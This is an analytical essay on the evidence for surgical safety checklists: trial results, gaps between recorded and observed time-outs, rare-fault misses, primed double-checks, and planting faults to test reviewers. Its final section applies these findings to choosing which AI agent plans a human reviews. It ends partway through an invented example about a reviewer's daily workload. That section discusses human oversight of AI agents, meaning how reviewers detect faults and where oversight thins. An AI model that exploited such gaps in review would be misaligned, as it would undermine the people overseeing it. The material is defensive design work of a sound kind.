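A stepped-wedge trial avoids both problems. Every group starts without the checklist and later switches to it, in an order that researchers draw by lot. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports such a trial in five surgical specialties, three at a large teaching hospital and two at a smaller one. After three months of normal care, the specialties switched one at a time, every three to four weeks.

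| Specialty | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic | – | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| Heart and chest | – | – | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| Brain and nerve | – | – | – | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| General | – | – | – | – | Checklist | Checklist |
| Urology | – | – | – | – | – | Checklist |

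The filled cells form the wedge. Researchers can compare each specialty's later patients with its earlier ones, using the specialty as its own control, and can also compare specialties within the same month. For example, if a better antibiotic had reached every specialty at step 2, patients in both general surgery and orthopaedics would have benefited, so the improvement would not look like an effect of the checklist.

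Complications occurred in 19.9% of the 2,212 procedures before the switch. For the period afterwards, people quote one of two figures from the paper. The rate was 12.4% across all 3,083 procedures, and 11.5% across the 2,263 in which the team carried out all three parts of the checklist. The team did only some of the checklist in another 613 procedures and none of it in 207.

The 12.4% complication rate, which includes everyone, is the better measure of what happens when a hospital adopts the checklist. The 11.5% rate includes only patients who got the whole checklist, and they weren't chosen at random; only the timing of each specialty's switch was. Teams may have skipped parts of the checklist in emergencies, where complications are more likely anyway, and leaving those patients out would make the checklist look more effective than it is. The paper's headline reduction of 42% uses the 11.5%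 rate, while including everyone gives 38%.

For both figures to be correct, about 15% of the 820 patients whose teams did not complete the checklist must have had complications, well below the 19.9% before the switch. Parts of the checklist may have helped these patients, or their teams may have picked up its habits without going through the items. Care, or the recording of complications, may also have been changing for other reasons.

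Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. At the smaller hospital they fell from 1.9% to 0.2%, but that result is based on very few deaths. Patients went home 0.8 days earlier on average.

This trial is the best evidence that the checklist reduces complications, but it is weaker than the word "randomised" suggests. It randomised the order in which five specialties adopted the checklist, rather than assigning each of the 5,295 patients individually. Patients in one specialty share surgeons, wards and habits, so they provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated patients. Haugen and colleagues did not calculate how similar patients within a specialty were, because they expected this to matter little in their design. With so few groups, the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

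The draw also put all three specialties at the large hospital before both at the smaller one, so at step 3, comparing specialties with and without the checklist meant comparing the two hospitals.

Orthopaedics switched to the checklist first, so it supplied 55% of the fully checked procedures but only 33% of the earlier ones. By a rough calculation from the paper's odds ratios, this change in mix would have lowered the complication rate by less than one percentage point, because heart and chest patients had by far the most complications and their share hardly changed. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, illness and time, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist. But that analysis included checklist patients only if they received all three parts.

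Chaudhary, Varma and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist and Postoperative Outcomes*, randomised 700 individual patients at one hospital in India. Patients in the checklist group averaged 0.80 complications each, compared with 0.97 in the other group, and fewer of them died. The staff knew which group each patient was in, though the patients did not. Staff may have carried good habits from the checklist cases into the others, which would hide part of the benefit. They may also have taken extra care with the checklist patients, or recorded their complications differently, which would exaggerate the benefit.

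### Which steps of care changed

If the checklist prevents infections, it should do so by changing what staff do. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization’s Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) looked for such changes in the same three specialties at the large Norwegian hospital, which had routinely recorded several steps of care.

| Step of care | Before (1,398) | After, all procedures (2,304) | After, all three parts used (1,743) | After, no part used (256) |
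|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics before incision | 54.5% | 63.1% | 68.5% | 46.1% |
| Warmed fluids | 54.8% | 64.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| Warmed blankets | 75.0% | 80.6% | 82.6% | 71.5% |
| Forced-air warming | 35.3% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 22.7% |
| Site marked | 69.4% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 54.7% |

Patients who get cold during surgery bleed more and have more infections. Both the sign-in and the time-out on the Norwegian checklist included items on keeping patients warm. The improvements in antibiotics and warming remained after adjustment for the type of operation and anaesthetic, but the improvement in site marking disappeared.

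The analysis cannot show which part of the checklist caused which change. Haugen and colleagues grouped procedures by how many parts the team had used, but did not compare individual parts, such as sign in alone with the time-out alone. Few teams used just one part. The analysis also did not test whether the antibiotic item improved antibiotic timing, though the link is reasonable given what the item covers.

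Infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%, a surprisingly large drop for such modest changes in care. In this study, giving antibiotics before the incision was associated with roughly half the odds of infection. On that basis, giving them to an extra 8.6% of patients should have lowered the infection rate by only about 0.4 percentage points, not 3.8. Warming more patients might explain some of the remaining drop, but probably not most of it.

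The last column of the table raises a further doubt. When teams used no part of the checklist, they gave fewer patients antibiotics before the incision than teams had before the trial. Yet only 3.9% of those patients had infections, little more than half the earlier rate. That is just ten infections, so chance may have played a part, but the low rate suggests that something besides the checklist was reducing infections, or reducing how often doctors recorded them.

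The research team's efforts are one possible explanation. Its members went into operating theatres to give advice, held meetings with staff, and put up posters showing how often surgical teams used the checklist. Some of that attention could have improved care for patients whose surgical teams skipped the checklist.

### Why Norway and Ontario disagree

Training is the most common explanation. Ontario did not require formal team training, whereas the Norwegian hospitals had a standard course and coaching in the theatre. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies showing a large benefit either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that ran from before the operation until the patient went home. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals used an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the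 checklist, though the quality of these programmes may have varied a great deal.

Ontario's results don't support the related idea that people do a check badly when someone forces it on them. There, 37 hospitals started in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began, but hospitals that had started earlier, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than the rest. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the Norwegian National Patient Safety Program*, mention that deaths fell in South Carolina after a statewide programme led by doctors, administrators and insurers. They credit the engagement of managers and staff for the checklist's survival in Norway, where staff at the large hospital recorded full use in 88% of procedures in 2017. Leadership is therefore a plausible factor, although a hospital with committed leaders is probably improving other things as well.

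Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because many had low-risk surgery. About 61% went home the same day, and a fifth had eye surgery. The Norwegian trial included heart and brain surgery and counted minor complications. These differences explain why the absolute changes were smaller in Ontario, but not why the proportional changes were smaller too. Among Ontario's emergency patients, deaths fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, a relative drop of about 9%, which is close to the drop for all patients. If there had been a large benefit that was hard to detect in low-risk patients, it should have been visible in this group.

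How much the checklist helps may depend more on how poor care was beforehand than on how risky the operations are. In the eight-hospital study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, which was not a statistically significant change. A reminder about antibiotics cannot help much where nearly everyone already gets them on time. Norway had room to improve, since a third of the patients in the follow-up analysis received no antibiotics before the trial, although some of them may not have needed any.

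Perhaps Ontario's teams recorded the checklist without really doing it. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. *Does the surgical safety checklist need a co-pilot* (2025) reports that researchers in other hospitals have found a large gap between what was recorded and what video showed. Nobody measured how well Ontario's teams performed the checks, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It is also convenient, because supporters of any procedure can blame a disappointing result on poor execution.

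Better execution does not guarantee a measurable benefit. Mohamed and colleagues describe an audit of 965 orthopaedic patients in which training raised use of the checklist from 7.9% to 96.9%. Complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6% and deaths from 1.9% to 1.6%, but neither change was significant. However, the audit was small. If it had about the same number of patients before and after the training, it had only a 40% chance of detecting a one-third fall in complications.

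Selective publication probably accounts for some of the conflict. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals and no true effect, chance would produce about five significant results, roughly half in each direction. If each hospital had studied itself and only those with significant improvements had published, readers would have seen six successes. Urbach and colleagues avoided this bias by including nearly every hospital in the province.

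Together, these explanations suggest a real but modest benefit in hospitals that already provide good care, and a larger one where basic steps are often missing. The Norwegian reduction of more than a third is probably larger than an ordinary hospital would see.

### Scoring time-outs on video

Comparing teams that do the checklist well with teams that do it badly seems a good way to test whether execution matters. *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 4,581 patients at a Texas medical centre. A system in five operating theatres recorded the surgery on video, and AI-based review measured how well teams followed the checklist.

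Patients whose teams scored higher on the time-out were less likely to die, with an odds ratio of 0.97, presumably per point. If the scale runs to 100, ten more points would be associated with 26% lower odds of death (0.97¹⁰ = 0.74).

But Singer, Molina and Li (2016), in *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist Performance*, found that teams with better leadership, communication and teamwork completed more of the checklist. Such teams might lose fewer patients even without it. Singer and colleagues also found that teams completed more of the checklist with older patients and in longer operations. Those patients are at greater risk, which would bias the comparison against the checklist.

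Emergencies could also create a misleading link between rushed time-outs and deaths. A team will hurry the time-out when a patient is bleeding to death, and the patient may die whatever the team says. The problem is worse for the debriefing at the end of surgery, which Al Abbas and colleagues also linked to lower mortality, because the bad outcome may cause the poor debriefing. A team whose patient has collapsed on the table is unlikely to hold a calm discussion before leaving the theatre.

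Teodor Grantcharov, one of the study's authors, invented the recording system, according to Peregrin (2023, *Black Box Technology Shines Light on Improving OR Safety, Efficiency*). The result is still worth considering, but it would be more convincing if another team found the same thing at another hospital.

Data from a Dutch hospital, discussed by Urbach and colleagues, show how strongly selection can affect such comparisons. After the hospital made the checklist mandatory, the odds of death were much lower than before for patients whose teams completed it (odds ratio 0.23), but 57% higher than before for patients whose teams did not do it at all. Nobody in the earlier period had the checklist either, so its absence cannot explain the increase. Teams must have been skipping it for sicker patients, which must also explain part of the lower odds of death among patients whose teams completed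 it.

### What the reviews add

Pooling studies reduces the effect of chance but does not remove a bias that many of them share. Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2018), in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, combined 11 studies with 453,292 patients. Checklist use was associated with 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications. The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

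Abbott and colleagues' new data covered 44,814 patients at 497 hospitals in 27 countries. Patients whose surgical teams used a checklist had about half the odds of dying, but just as many complications. If the checklist saved lives by preventing infections and bleeding, it should have reduced complications too. Perhaps hospitals that use checklists are better at saving patients who develop complications. The researchers acknowledge that their findings could reflect the general quality of care in these hospitals.

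de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reviewed 25 studies, only two of them randomised trials, and chose not to calculate an average. That was probably wise, given how much the hospitals and methods differ. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) identifies a gap that makes all these results harder to interpret: few researchers have described how teams actually go through the checklist.

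The newest reviews are more positive but have little new evidence. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that checklists reduce complications and deaths, but they did not formally grade the quality of the studies. A 2026 review for heart surgeons, *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, links checklists to fewer complications and deaths across many specialties. Both are narrative reviews, and neither resolves the conflict between the Norway and Ontario findings. A large new trial would be hard to arrange because many countries already require the checklist and have no hospitals left to serve as controls. Researchers could still randomise hospitals to different kinds of training or to a shorter list.

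### Operations on the wrong side

The time-out began as a way to prevent operations on the wrong patient or limb, but the large studies provide almost no evidence of how well it does that. Haynes and colleagues, the Ontario researchers and the Norwegian researchers all left wrong-site surgery off their lists of complications. It is so rare that even 100,000 operations might include only a few cases.

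Mohamed and colleagues say the evidence shows that checklists significantly reduce wrong-site surgery. Their main figure for orthopaedics comes from researchers who examined 133 wrong-site incidents in a British safety database and estimated that proper use of the checklist could have prevented 83% of those that harmed a patient and 15% of the near misses. The 83% is probably too high, because people reading an incident report already know which side was correct, while a team in the operating theatre might have checked the patient against a booking that was itself wrong.

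The check can be worthwhile even if it misses many errors. Suppose that the wrong patient or side reaches the time-out once in 50,000 operations, that the team catches half of these errors, and that each uncaught error costs £1 million in harm and compensation. Confirming the patient, site and procedure is then worth £10 per operation (0.5 × £1,000,000 ÷ 50,000). If theatre time costs £20 a minute, the team can spend half a minute on the check before it costs more than it saves. That is enough time for one person to read from the consent form while another looks at the mark on the patient.

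## How to tell a working review from a formality

A time-out is worth the time it takes only if the team spends it checking. A review is a formality when people record it as done but no longer examine the work, and its paperwork can look exactly like that of a careful review. The best measurements of the difference come from operating theatres, where researchers have compared staff records with video or direct observation.

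### Recorded and observed completion

*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) studied 212 blood-vessel operations at one Belgian hospital. Staff recorded an average of 95.5% of the time-out items as done, but video showed only 46.8% being done. The main exception was the check of the patient's name, for which the record and the video roughly agreed.

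*Does the surgical safety checklist need a co-pilot* gives almost the same figures for 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen, 95% recorded and 47% observed. The researchers counted a time-out item as done only if somebody said it aloud between the anaesthetic and the incision. A nurse's silent reading of the wristband did not count, so part of the gap may be checks that staff did silently. Silent checks are a poor explanation for the missing sign-outs, though. The records showed a sign-out in 93% of operations and the video in 80%, so staff recorded at least six that did not take place when they should have.

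Other studies found very different rates. *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) used the same video system for 7,243 operations at seven North American centres. In *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), observers watched 294 operations at five British hospitals. *How We Really WHO* (Yoong, Reilly and colleagues, 2025) observed 70 obstetric and gynaecological cases and reported by far the best result.

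| Study | Operations with a time-out | How much of the time-out teams completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rennie and colleagues | 87.7% | 46.8% of items |
| *Does the surgical safety checklist need a co-pilot* | 100% | 47% of items |
| Riley and colleagues | 98.4% | About 24% of prompts (calculated from two subgroups) |
| *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* | 87.4% | All information in 54.9% of time-outs |
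| Yoong and colleagues | 100% | 92% of items |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The British figure of 54.9% is the share of time-outs with nothing missing, which is a harder standard than the share of items completed. If a team completes each of seven items 92% of the time and its omissions are independent, it will complete all seven in only 56% of its time-outs (0.92⁷). So the British teams may have been about as thorough as the ones that Yoong and colleagues watched.

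Yoong and colleagues' figure is twice the Danish one, even though they used a stricter definition. They counted an item only if one person asked and another answered properly, rather than whenever anyone mentioned it. The hospitals may have differed. Among the five British hospitals, the share of time-outs that covered everything ranged from 15% to 83%. Staff may also behave better in front of an observer than in front of a camera. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on the Belgian study, argues that people gradually stop noticing the recording equipment.

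Grantcharov invented the equipment and co-wrote the Danish and North American studies, and a large gap between hospital records and actual performance helps to sell the equipment. But the British observers, who had no such equipment, also concluded that performance was much worse than hospital records indicated.

A high completion rate does not guarantee that the team is paying attention either. In 92.8% of the cases that Yoong and colleagues observed, at least two team members were busy with something else during the time-out.

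### A completed time-out that missed the error

A team can hold its time-out and still cut in the wrong place. Corbett (2025), in *CORESS Feedback*, describes such a case from a confidential reporting system for surgeons. A four-year-old girl was due to have surgery for an umbilical hernia, a bulge at the navel. She was upset and hard to examine, so a trainee surgeon tried to calm her by drawing the site mark as a smiley face. The trainee drew it on her upper abdomen, although the consent form correctly named an umbilical hernia.

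Nobody inspected the mark when the patient arrived in theatre. The team held the time-out before the trainee had scrubbed, and then cleaned and draped the patient. By then the trainee believed the operation was for a hernia in the upper abdomen, and cut at the smiley face. The consultant came in just after the incision, noticed the mistake and carried out the correct operation.

An observer scoring this time-out might well have given it full marks. The consent form and the mark on the skin disagreed, and the team needed to compare them. Anyone who can see ink can answer yes to "Site marked?" without comparing the two. A better check would be to read out the consent form while someone points to where the surgeon will cut, preferably after draping, because the trainee had time to form a wrong idea between the check and the incision.

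### Long lists and rare faults

Every extra item takes time and draws attention away from the important ones. The Danish time-out had eight items and a median length of 42 seconds, or about five seconds an item. The Danish results are only weak evidence that people complete shorter lists better. Teams spoke 40% of the 15 sign-in items, 47% of the eight time-out items and 57% of the five sign-out items, but the 57% appears to leave out the nine operations that had no sign-out. Counting those as zero lowers it to about 46%, about the same as for the time-out. Sign-in also took place while staff were coming and going, which would lower its score whatever its length.

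Corbett gives a clearer example of a checklist that wore people out. Staff on a hospital ward checked the resuscitation trolley every morning and ticked each item as present. One morning somebody ticked the pacemaker leads when they were missing. When a patient's heart stopped, the missing leads caused a considerable delay in restarting it. Staff said the list was complex and took too long, and that the check seemed unnecessary because there was usually nothing wrong.

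People find it hard to stay attentive when a check almost never finds a fault. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured this effect in a hospital's breast cancer screening. Over nine months they added 50 X-ray cases with known cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of all cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted ones. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

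The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But one would expect them to take more care in the clinic, where they thought every patient was real.

Many laboratory experiments have produced the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, while their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changes. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in how much evidence people need, which suggests that publication bias has exaggerated the average shift.

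Boredom also matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses in their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

These experiments complicate the formula for the value of a review, p × d × L − c, because a reviewer's chance of detecting a fault (d) tends to fall as faults become rarer (lower p). If better training cuts the share of faulty proposals from 2% to 0.2%, the loss that review prevents falls by more than nine-tenths, since the reviewer also catches a smaller share of the faults that remain.

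The size of the effect may not carry over from images to permits and tickets. Wrong-site surgery is far rarer than the targets in most of these experiments, and extremely rare targets seem to be missed even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

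### Second checkers who already know the answer

Many hospitals have two nurses check a drug before a child receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. It is primed if the first nurse tells the second nurse the answer first, for instance by asking, "This is five millilitres of paracetamol, all right?"

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, 92.5% got a primed one, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Only 36 (1.0%) got an independent one. Among the doses that required a double-check, those that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65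 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses for which the rules did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those. The evidence is too weak to conclude that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones do not, because the confidence interval for voluntary checks (0.54 to 0.95) overlaps heavily with the one for compulsory checks. Only 231 of the doses that required a check had a missing or incomplete one, so the comparison group was small. Careful nurses may also have been more likely to ask for a voluntary check.

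Nurses have practical reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's units, found that primed checks had emerged as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign, when there were too few people and too little time for anything more. One nurse saw no point in repeating the process for a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

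A second person can still help after being primed by the first person's findings. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy*, Cymek (2024) had people search images that simulated breast X-rays. Some second inspectors could see the first inspector's marks, and they spent less time searching than first inspectors did. Even so, in the final block of images, these pairs found about 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone. Pairs whose second inspector saw no marks found 70%.

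The likely difference from the hospital wards is that Cymek's second inspectors always saw the whole image, so they could find something new even if the marks influenced them. A nurse who sees only a filled syringe and hears the dose has much less to examine. Reviewers who cannot work independently should at least see the original prescription, drawing or script as well as the proposer's summary.

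### Responsibility spread over several signatures

Two people who share a check may each do less of it. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team's result to count, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the partners did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they worked as hard as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

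When a form has five signature boxes under the single word "approved", each signer can assume that one of the others has looked at the difficult part. That may be part of what goes wrong with such forms. The assumption is harder to make on a permit where each signature has its own meaning.

### Rank, haste and targets

Senior people can weaken a review by treating it as unimportant. In the Belgian study, more experienced surgeons were less likely to start or complete the time-out. Experience itself may not be the cause, since senior surgeons might work with teams they know well and feel less need to talk. Turley and Brindle argue that surgeons show everyone else how much the checklist matters. A junior nurse is unlikely to insist on an item that the surgeon has just skipped.

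Survey evidence is mixed on whether the rank of the person leading a time-out matters. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, surveyed 328 staff at four Chinese hospitals. Only 45% said that every operation they performed had a time-out, and 31% said that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses all stopped work for it. How well staff said they carried out the time-out was linked to the job title of whoever started it and the hospital's system of supervision, among other factors. In Yoong and colleagues' study, however, the likelihood of speaking up averaged 8.8 out of 10, whichever profession led the time-out. That score is hard to interpret unless someone in the room had a reason to object.

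Time pressure encourages people to complete the record early. Corbett describes a woman who was due to have a suspected skin cancer removed from her shoulder. The surgeon had expected to spend the day in a clinic and was running late. To "save time", staff had filled in the checklist before the operating list began and recorded the site as marked, though nobody had marked it. The surgeon removed the wrong lesion, and the woman needed another operation to remove the cancer.

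After an inspection, the hospital had introduced a safety briefing before each operating list. Staff were not used to it, so it delayed the start and added to the rush. Managers who add a check should allow time for it, or people may take the time from an older check.

Targets can lead staff to care more about the record than the check. Turley and Brindle note that in ordinary audits the person who reports compliance belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good figures. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported at least 98%. None of these studies compared hospitals with and without targets, so the effect of targets on honesty is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a nurse can tick a box much faster than a surgical team can hold a discussion.

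### Five signs a manager can measure

No single number can identify a formality, because each has an innocent explanation. Combining several of them helps.

| Sign | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A reviewer who never rejects anything may not be reading | Proposers may prepare well, or correct faults before the formal decision |
| Time per review | Nobody can examine a proposal in less time than it takes to read | An expert can be quick, and a slow reviewer may be distracted |
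| Questions and amendments | The reviewer has engaged with the content | Reviewers can ask trivial questions to look busy, and good proposals need few changes |
| Observed against recorded completion | How far the record can be trusted | People behave better when watched, and saying an item aloud is not the same as checking it |
| Detection of planted faults | The share of such faults that the reviewer catches | The result applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody planted |

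An approval rate of 100% means little until the reviewer has handled a lot of proposals. Suppose 2% of proposals are faulty and the reviewer catches half of them, and so sends back one proposal in 100. This reviewer is useful, but still has a 13% chance of approving 200 proposals in a row (0.99²⁰⁰). The chance of approving 1,000 in a row is about one in 23,000. After a run that long, either the proposals are much better than assumed or the reviewer is missing more of the faulty ones.

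Review time is most useful for spotting reviews that were too short to be careful. In *The surgical time-out*, Zagarese, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) timed heart surgery teams and found that their time-outs lasted between 14 and 127 seconds. Teams that considered the time-out useful took longer over it, and their nurses left the room less often to fetch instruments. But after adjusting for the surgeon and the hospital, the researchers found no clear relationship between the length of the time-out and the number of those trips. Requiring every team to take two minutes would therefore probably achieve little. A manager can still question an approval that was too quick for the reviewer to have read the document, such as 20 seconds for a 40-page procedure.

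Counting questions rewards reviewers who ask many. It is better to read a sample of the amendments and decide which would have prevented harm. Correcting a server name counts for more than asking the author to fill in an empty box. Managers should also find out what happens before submission, because the ticket may not show that a reviewer spent an hour helping the author.

A few dozen observations can be enough to estimate how much of a checklist people complete. The Danish researchers observed 45 operations and estimated average completion across the whole checklist at 47%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 50%. A manager could watch a random sample of permits or time-outs each quarter, without announcing which ones, and score separately whether people said each item and whether they looked at the evidence for it. In an IT department, a log of which files the reviewer opened can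 serve a similar purpose, although it does not prove that anyone read them.

### Planting faults

Unlike the other signs, planted faults give a known number of faults to find. A reviewer who approves every real proposal but catches most of the planted faults is probably receiving good proposals. If the reviewer misses most of the planted faults, the approvals are much weaker evidence that the real proposals are good.

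Airports already test baggage screeners with software that projects false images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test. Those whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must have more training.

The method needs safeguards to keep planted faults that nobody catches from reaching the real system. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases invented names and numbers, and kept them out of the official results. They revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to report it as abnormal. An IT department could submit a ticket with the wrong server name and arrange for the system to block it after approval. Putting a wrong name in a real operation or a wrong flange on a real permit would be reckless,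 so hospitals and industrial plants should use simulations.

Simulations can show how often staff miss errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff prepared a drug in a room that contained deliberate errors. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy, 60% a mismatch between the patient's wristband and the electronic record, and 63% an expired drug. The typical participant performed just one of the seven parts of a proper double-check. Anyone entering a room with that name would expect errors, so staff may well do worse on an ordinary shift.

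A test with few planted faults gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. With 35 out of 50, the interval narrows to between 55% and 82%, which is enough to tell a good review from a formality but not to rank two reasonably good reviewers. The faults should also resemble the ones that cause real damage. A missing signature is easy to plant and easy to find, so catching one is weak evidence that the reviewer would notice a missing step.

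### Which remedies have worked

Planting faults may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for rare letters. Students who saw 50 extra targets scattered among 250 ordinary trials got better at finding the real ones. A single block of extra trials in the middle of the session, half of them containing a target, worked about as well. But in a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the students had seen it. A reviewer who regularly sees planted server names may therefore get better at spotting wrong server names but not missing backups.

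Several other remedies for missing rare faults have not worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets helped, and they also caused more false alarms. Making people wait before they could answer did not solve the problem, which is a reason to doubt software that disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds. According to Becker and colleagues, showing searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not solve it either.

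Feedback can help or harm, depending on its content. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people even more inclined to say that nothing was there. If faults are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that the reviewer was right to find nothing. Feedback on individual effort, by contrast, removed the loss from shared monitoring. It seems sensible to tell reviewers how they did on planted faults and what they missed, and to avoid congratulating them on every uneventful approval.

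Evidence from hospital wards is thinner. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, four of which tested ways to get nurses to double-check more often. Visual reminders, training with feedback, and audits using barcodes each increased double-checking in at least some studies. But the evaluations were limited and inconsistent, and more frequent double-checking may not reduce errors, especially if the first nurse tells the second what to expect. Zhao and colleagues suggest requiring double-checks only where the risk is higher and making sure a second nurse is available.

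Team introductions look promising in surgery. In Riley and colleagues' study, teams that introduced themselves completed 31.3% of the time-out prompts, compared with 18.7% for other teams. More of their members also stopped what they were doing (80.3% compared with 72%). Nobody assigned teams to make introductions, so they may just be a habit of teams that take the time-out seriously. The scoring could also explain the difference in prompts. If the introduction counted as one of eight prompts, it would add 12.5 percentage points, almost the whole gap. That would not explain why more people stopped working.

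Turley and Brindle recommend adapting the checklist to each team's work because they say a poor fit reduces compliance, but they report no test of this. Adaptation can easily make a list longer. The Danish hospital's adapted version of the WHO checklist had 28 items instead of 19, and staff said fewer than half of them aloud. A team that wants a shorter list could start with the items that observers rarely hear and ask whether each has ever caught a problem. Some will be useless, but others may guard against problems so rare and serious that the team should keep the items and find a better way to check them.

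An electronic checklist did not close the gap in Belgium. Teams used one for 142 of the operations and paper for the other 70, and they completed fewer items with the electronic version. Turley and Brindle still find the result encouraging because communication and engagement were no worse. That is somewhat reassuring for a hospital that has already bought the software, but it is a poor reason for a hospital using paper to switch.

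## Deciding which agent plans a person should approve

A hospital can hold a time-out before every operation because each surgical team does only a few operations a day. A company's AI agents may propose hundreds of tasks a day, so the company has to decide which plans a person will read. The older fields can help with that decision, but agents differ from surgeons and maintenance crews in ways that affect how well the lessons apply.

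### Volume, repeated faults and cheap reversal

The volume of work makes it harder to justify having a person approve every plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewers may also get worse at the job, because people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that people were already less involved in harder work, with some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

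Agents' mistakes are also more likely to repeat. If one fitter misreads a tag, the next may well read it correctly, but copies of the same AI model tend to go wrong in the same way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between the errors in two answers from the same model to estimation questions, which makes 30 answers worth about as much as 1.1 independent ones (30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906)). Because a fault found in one plan may also be in a hundred others, repetition strengthens the case for some human review, but not for reading every plan. If half the plans of one type share a fault, someone who reads five of them at random has a 97% chance of seeing at least one faulty plan.

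Much of what agents do is easy to test or reverse, which weakens the case for approval beforehand. An agent can edit a copy of a program, run the tests and discard the copy if they fail. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that software is unusual in this respect, because programs can check the output and errors show up quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to judge the work.

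Anthropic had a Claude model classify nearly a million sampled actions, each in isolation, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if plans had 50 actions, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of plans would contain at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The real share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain plans.

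### One reviewer and 300 plans a day

In this invented example, a company's agents submit 300 plans a day, and one reviewer has five hours a day to read them. Thirty of the plans are high-loss, meaning they are hard to undo or could cause a large loss, and the other 270 are ordinary. In each group, 2% of plans are faulty. A fault costs £20,000 in a high-loss plan and £200 in an ordinary one. The reviewer catches fewer faults with less time for each plan.

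| | Review all 300 plans | Review only the 30 high-loss plans |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per plan | 1 | 10 |
| Share of faults caught | 15% | 70% |
| Faults among the plans reviewed, per day | 6 | 0.6 |
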